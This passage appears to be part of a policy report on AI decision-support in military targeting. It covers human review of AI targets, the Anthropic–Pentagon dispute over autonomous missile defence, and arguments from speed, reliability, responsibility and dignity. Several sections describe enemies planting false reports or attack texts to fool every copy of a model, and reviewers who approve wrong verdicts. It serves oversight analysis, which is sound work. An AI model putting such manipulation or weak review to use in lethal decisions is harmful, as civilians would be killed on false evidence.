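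The White House memorandum holds commanders accountable, on the premise that responsibility gives people a reason to check. But accountability works only if someone discovers the mistake, and a successful deception may stay hidden. Accountability also doesn't give officers the time or evidence they need to check properly.

Even people who want rules disagree about how strict they should be. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, told the magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that lawmakers would be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved. Annual reviews like those the memorandum orders would partly address this concern.

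Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, would keep the human reviewer and define what the reviewer must do. They propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems and naming one accountable person for each attack that involves AI-generated targets. Operators would have to review each of these targets carefully at every stage of the targeting process. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they already review new weapons.

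Reviewing every target at every stage is labor-intensive but possible. If an army reviewed 1,000 targets a day at six stages, and each review took ten minutes, it would need 125 people working eight-hour days. That is far fewer than worked in the targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war, though the reviews would still slow the process.

They would also require the Pentagon to preserve the model's written reasoning and to favour suppliers whose models produce reasoning that people can read and trust. Medical tests by Linzmayer and Elhadad support this, because errors were easier to detect from the full reasoning than from the visible answers. A supplier's promise that the reasoning is faithful would need testing too.

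The 2026 defence act calls for a standard framework for assessing military AI models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund tests of decision-support systems before that framework is ready. They propose realistic simulated "military ranges", where testers would test the systems under time pressure and in situations that could escalate, and measure how faithfully the systems follow their operators' intent. They also want automated tools that find and fix weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

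These tests would mainly measure the software. Testers could also alter the files on the same ranges and count how many wrong verdicts officers reject. The directive, the AI Act and the declaration set no minimum for that number, so an organisation can comply with all three without knowing how many wrong verdicts its reviewers would approve.

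## Arguments for and against leaving the decision to the model

A rule that requires human approval is based on the view that a person should make the final decision. Some officials and engineers reject this view for decisions they think people make too slowly or too emotionally. Critics reply that today's models are unreliable, that the same trick can fool every copy of a model, or that no machine should decide whether someone dies. The strength of these arguments depends largely on the task, since shooting down a missile and attacking a barn differ in the time available, the evidence and the harm a mistake could cause.

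### The missile-defence question put to Anthropic

The best-known argument for letting a machine decide came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's AI work, asked Dario Amodei whether Claude could help stop missiles heading for the United States, given Anthropic's ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The two sides disagree about the answer.

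Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, first reported the early December 2025 exchange about hypersonic missiles. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called this "patently false" and said every version of the contract Anthropic had proposed allowed missile defence. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a defence official described an intercontinental missile instead and placed the meeting in January.

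Michael later repeated the accusation by name. Michael said that Anthropic's answer was "just call me every time something happens" and that 20 people in the room could confirm it (Pirate Wires, 2026).

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites a declaration in which Michael dates the meeting to 4 December 2025. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its limits on use. The parties did not dispute that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or shut down a model the Pentagon has installed. Claude would have kept working if nobody at Anthropic had answered the phone, though the Pentagon might have broken its contract by going ahead.

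In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael says that Anthropic offered exceptions for hypersonic missiles and drone swarms. He objected to working by exceptions at all, because nobody could predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Both sides therefore accepted that a machine may sometimes fire at a missile without waiting for a person, but they disagreed about who should decide which other cases qualify.

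### What a 90-second deadline can justify

The speed argument is that the machine should decide when an attack leaves too little time for a person to do so, because an automatic response is better than none. In Michael's example, defenders have 90 seconds to hit a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound, and must tell the warhead from decoys, which a human operator could not do by eye. Michael considers the risk low because the interception happens in space and the target is an incoming weapon.

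The unequal harm from the two errors strengthens the argument. If missing a nuclear warhead is 10,000 times as bad as wasting an interceptor, the rule described earlier favours firing at anything with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being a warhead. But the defence can run out of interceptors. If it has ten and faces one warhead among 20 objects that look alike, choosing targets at random gives it only a 50% chance of firing at the warhead. The decoys are adversarial input, and a fast classifier may be of little use if they can fool it.

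The tight deadline and the decoys may also come at different stages of a missile's flight. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Golden Dome Missile Defense System, With Todd Harrison*, Harrison explains that a missile is easiest to see while its booster burns, before it can release decoys. Defenders would have very little time for a human to decide during that phase. Classification becomes harder after the booster burns out.

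None of this requires a language model. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge* (2025) describes satellites that track heat from missiles, and related research that uses machine learning to combine data from different sensors. A classifier trained on such measurements doesn't need to read or write sentences. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 1.7 kilometres a second, so it would fly more than eight kilometres in the five seconds a model might spend writing an explanation. Michael's example is a good argument for automation, but the public accounts do not explain what Claude would have added.

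The argument is also much weaker for the barn. The trucks may leave within the hour, but the army usually has time to take another photograph. Even in air defence, a quick answer can do more harm than no answer, as when a Patriot battery shot down a British jet.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, expected the pressure to automate to grow. Enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its operator, which gives armies a reason to do without the operator. Once one army has weapons that act without human approval, its opponents also have less time to respond and a reason to build their own. The speed argument is therefore partly circular, because armies that automate create the short deadlines that then justify further automation. An agreement between armies could slow this down, but a country facing missiles today cannot rely on one.

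### Fear, anger and the accuracy argument

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. A robot need not have these emotions, and since it does not have to protect itself, it can hold fire when unsure of a target. Better sensors would also help. Arkin concludes that if such robots eventually cause fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers, they are worth developing even if they still make mistakes.

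Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. These figures support the premise that people often fall short, but they aren't evidence of how well a machine would do. Arkin lists telling combatants from civilians among the problems engineers still have to solve.

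The argument applies best to a frightened soldier at a checkpoint. The officer reading the barn file is in no danger and can already wait. Arkin also raises the concern that people may find killing easier at a distance because they do not see its results. But replacing the officer with a model would not restore awareness of those results.

Arkin's prediction that robots need not share a human weakness under stress looks doubtful for language models. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin cites as a partial cause of the USS Vincennes disaster. The models in the *WARBENCH* simulations tended to ignore contradictions in the intelligence they were given, even without stress. Arkin had in mind robots with the laws of war built into their software as explicit rules, whereas a language model learns from human writing and may pick up human habits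 of reasoning.

Better accuracy on ordinary cases would not be enough to justify leaving the decision to the model. Suppose a model errs on 2% of ordinary cases and 40% of those an enemy has tampered with, while a person working alone errs on 5% and 25%. The model makes fewer errors overall as long as the enemy tampers with fewer than one case in six. An army can't assume the share will stay that low, because the enemy chooses how many cases to tamper with.

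### Amodei's argument from reliability

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that Anthropic should not supply its models for fully autonomous weapons. He says that today's most capable models are too unreliable to run such weapons safely, and that a company should not knowingly supply a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. He adds that without proper oversight, these weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary safeguards do not yet exist.

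This conclusion could change as models become more reliable. Amodei does not rule out autonomous weapons later, and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models' reliability. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), 14 scholars who filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, say they go further than Amodei because they oppose such weapons in principle. They agree with him only that using today's models for autonomous targeting would be highly imprudent.

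The Pentagon's best reply is that the customer can judge reliability for itself. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests. The Pentagon also knows where it will use a weapon, and a laser that shoots down drones over a base may need less judgement than a missile aimed at a village. But Amodei told Michael in an email that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, which a customer's tests might not reveal.

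"Reliable enough" also needs a numerical threshold, which Amodei's statement does not give. An army could set a maximum error rate based on the harm each mistake would cause, then use an adaptive attacker to test whether models stay below it. Models became much better at resisting hidden instructions during 2026, so a judgement made in February may already be out of date for some tasks, though not necessarily for identifying targets.

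The reliability argument also applies to uses that Anthropic permits. Suppose a model is wrong about 2% of targets, and reviewers accept 70% of its wrong verdicts. Human approval then lowers the error rate to 1.4%. If 2% is too high for an autonomous weapon, 1.4% also seems too high for a system that recommends targets to an officer.

### One weakness in every copy

If every unit in an army relies on the same model, an enemy who finds a text that fools the model can use it against all of them. Human reviewers differ in experience and suspicion, so a text that fools one may not fool another. This is a reason to keep people in the process even if the model is more accurate on average.

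Suppose an enemy plants the same false report in 20 villages on one night, and the report has a 30% chance of fooling any given reader. If 20 officers judge it independently, about six will believe it, and the chance that all 20 do is less than one in a billion. If 20 copies of one model all react in the same way, the average number of errors is still six, but there is a 30% chance that all 20 copies are fooled. An enemy with a private copy of the model can improve those odds by testing reports on it first and sending only one that fools it.

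The files would differ from village to village, so an attack text that works on one may fail on another, just as the attack texts found for Jev often failed on other tasks.

A deployed model also keeps its weaknesses until it is replaced. According to evidence before the court, Claude models do not change after the Pentagon deploys them. Anthropic must train a new model to make any change, and the Pentagon must then test it. Software around the model could block a known attack text sooner, but the attacker may only have to reword the text to get past it.

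The best reply is that people are less independent than this example assumes. Officers share training and habits, and often read the same file. Patriot crews had learned to trust the same system, and Ukraine's wooden decoys fooled Russian forces repeatedly. An army can also install a corrected model everywhere once it is ready, whereas retraining thousands of officers could take months.

Using several different models would remove part of the problem without adding people, although the same lie may mislead them all. The argument therefore supports varied reviewers with separate sources of evidence more strongly than it supports human reviewers in particular, since twenty officers who see only the model's summary would add little variety.

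### Natural language as a medium for command

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone (2026) argues that nobody can command language models reliably enough for high-stakes work because they take their instructions in natural language, and that better models would not remove this limit. A command in a programming language has one meaning, and the programmer must spell out everything the computer needs. Ordinary sentences are often ambiguous, so listeners fill the gaps from context, and people also use language to deceive.

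Soldiers also misunderstand orders. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, in which a vague order led to disaster. Soldiers now use standard formats for orders and repeat messages back to the sender. Freestone recommends similar precautions for language models, such as structured prompts and having the model restate a request before acting on it. These precautions make misunderstandings less likely but also make the models slower and less flexible.

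Freestone advises the army to assume that an attacker will compromise such systems at some point, and to use them only for tasks where the consequences would be minor, such as summarising and translation. But a summary can determine what an officer believes, so its risk depends on how it is used. Freestone also gives sorting information into important and unimportant as an example of a tightly limited task, because the worst outcomes are missing something important or drawing attention to something trivial. However, missing a warning of an attack could be catastrophic.

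The strongest objection to Freestone's argument is that readers can make fewer errors even if the language stays the same. People differ greatly in how well they resolve ambiguous sentences, and a model could improve at this too. A classifier's instructions also have to convey much less than those of an agent that carries out open-ended orders. The army can write one precise question, test it on thousands of cases and allow only three answers. This removes much of the ambiguity in the command, but the observer's message and the villagers' posts remain ordinary language that may be unclear or false, and a human reviewer has to interpret them too.

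Freestone also argues that people are easier to trust because they risk punishment and shame if they lie, whereas a model has no comparable stake in being honest. This is a reason to keep a responsible person in command, but it does not help that person detect a false report from an enemy who expects to escape punishment.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. In his view, someone must be justly responsible for each death in war, both so that courts can punish crimes and as a minimum of respect for the dead. He argues that nobody can be justly responsible for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

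Sparrow illustrates the responsibility gap with a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers cannot predict everything the system learns, and they may have warned the army that it could choose wrongly. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not control its choice of target. Blaming the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer punishment. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices without being fully responsible for them. A child might be a more reliable assassin than a bomb dropped from a great height, so making a weapon more reliable does not settle who is responsible for what it does.

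Requiring human approval only partly avoids the problem. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but depends on an identification that software has already made. If the identification is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame, and the officer with the barn file is in the same position.

One reply is that a senior official could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. This would give courts and grieving families someone to hold to account, and might make the official more careful about using it. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to punish people for choices they did not control. The reply is more convincing if the official could have tested the weapon properly or refused to deploy it, because the official is then blamed for their own decision.

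Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the idea that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. In the Uehiro Centre's *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons Is Getting Wrong* (2017), Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". This fits current language models reasonably well, because companies train them, armies connect them to databases, and commanders decide how much checking to require. An enemy who plants a false report shares the blame. It is then difficult to divide responsibility among so many people, and the records needed to do so are often missing or secret.

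*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that the nearest person takes the blame for a system they could hardly control. The term compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency cooling pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had also ignored repeated problems with clogged filters. Blaming the operators alone hid the decisions that had made their mistakes likely.

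An officer who approves a strike in seconds could end up in the same position. If the file is false and the software never displayed a second source, the officer can be punished for an error they had little chance to catch. Removing the officer would end that unfairness but could widen Sparrow's responsibility gap. A better remedy is to give the officer real control, or to blame whoever chose the system and set the pace of work.

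### The dignity objection

Some critics would oppose killing by machine even if it were accurate and someone accepted responsibility. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that a decision to kill requires a person who can weigh the value of the life at stake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, killing by machine violates human dignity because the machine processes its victim as data without understanding what it means to die. These critics conclude that armies should never allow it.

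The Catholic scholars also argue from the traditional rules of just war, which require an attacker to judge whether the expected harm is proportionate to the military goal and to spare civilians. They regard these as acts of practical judgement that pattern matching cannot replace, so a weapon that selects and attacks people without human oversight cannot meet these rules by definition.

Opponents can reply that ordinary weapons do not meet this standard either. A gunner who shells a position from 20 kilometres away doesn't consider each person there, and nobody considers the individuals a landmine will kill. A defender of the objection may answer that landmines are wrong for that reason, and that the gunner at least decides to attack a particular place. A stronger argument against the objection is that if a machine would kill ten civilians where soldiers would kill 20, insisting on human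 judgement means ten more deaths, and those victims have dignity too. Anyone who still prefers the soldiers must believe that the way people are killed can matter more than the number killed.

The dignity objection barely applies to missile defence, because shooting down an unmanned missile doesn't involve a decision to kill anyone. It also gives little support to rushed human approval, because an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming a name has hardly weighed the value of a life. If dignity requires real deliberation, that procedure violates it almost as much as a fully autonomous weapon does.

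### Human control with seconds to decide

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts of the situation. The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That person may be a designer or commander and does not have to approve each action.

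An officer who has 20 seconds for the barn file and reads 240 words a minute can read about 80 words, enough for the verdict and a short explanation. If the barn really holds irrigation pipe, tracking requires that this fact can stop the strike. The fact cannot stop it if the model has missed the pipe and the officer has no time to look at the photograph. More time would not help if every item in the file were false, because nothing in the process would then respond to what is in the barn.

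The officer may not meet the tracing condition either, because the training course was short and never covered how enemies manipulate the model. The commander who set the 20-second limit might meet it, if he or she understood how often such checks fail. In that case the commander is mainly responsible, which answers Elish's concern better than blaming whoever pressed the button.

By contrast, a missile-defence system could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot. A commander who knows its limits could switch it on over an empty stretch of sea and off when friendly aircraft approach. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) similarly endorses confining autonomous weapons to narrow roles, and it criticises relying on human oversight to make up for their limited ability to tell legitimate targets from others.

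The two conditions are hard to measure, and nobody has set a minimum for how reliably a system must respond to the facts. An army could test part of the tracking condition by preparing pairs of cases that differ only in what the barn really contains, planting the same falsehood in both, and counting how often the final decisions differ as they should. If the two decisions are the same in every pair, human approval has not made the system respond to the facts.

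### Objections that better models would remove

Some of these objections depend on how well current models perform, while others would apply to a nearly perfect one.

| Objection | Likely effect of a better model |
|---|---|
| The model makes too many mistakes | Removes the objection, if error rates are low enough under adaptive attack |
| One weakness affects every copy | Makes weaknesses rarer, but leaves the copies identical |
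| Natural language is ambiguous | Reduces misunderstandings, though Freestone expects them to persist |
| The evidence is false | Helps if the model notices a contradiction or can ask for another source |
| Nobody can fairly take responsibility | Does not remove the objection, and may strengthen it if the model acts more independently |
| A powerless reviewer takes the blame | Makes mistakes rarer, but not the blame fairer |
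| Killing by machine violates dignity | None |

Even the first row needs care, because a better model also changes how people review its verdicts. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and its reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, go from accepting 20% of wrong verdicts to accepting 80%. The final error rate stays at 0.4%, and the army's reviewers are less prepared for an enemy who learns how to fool the model.
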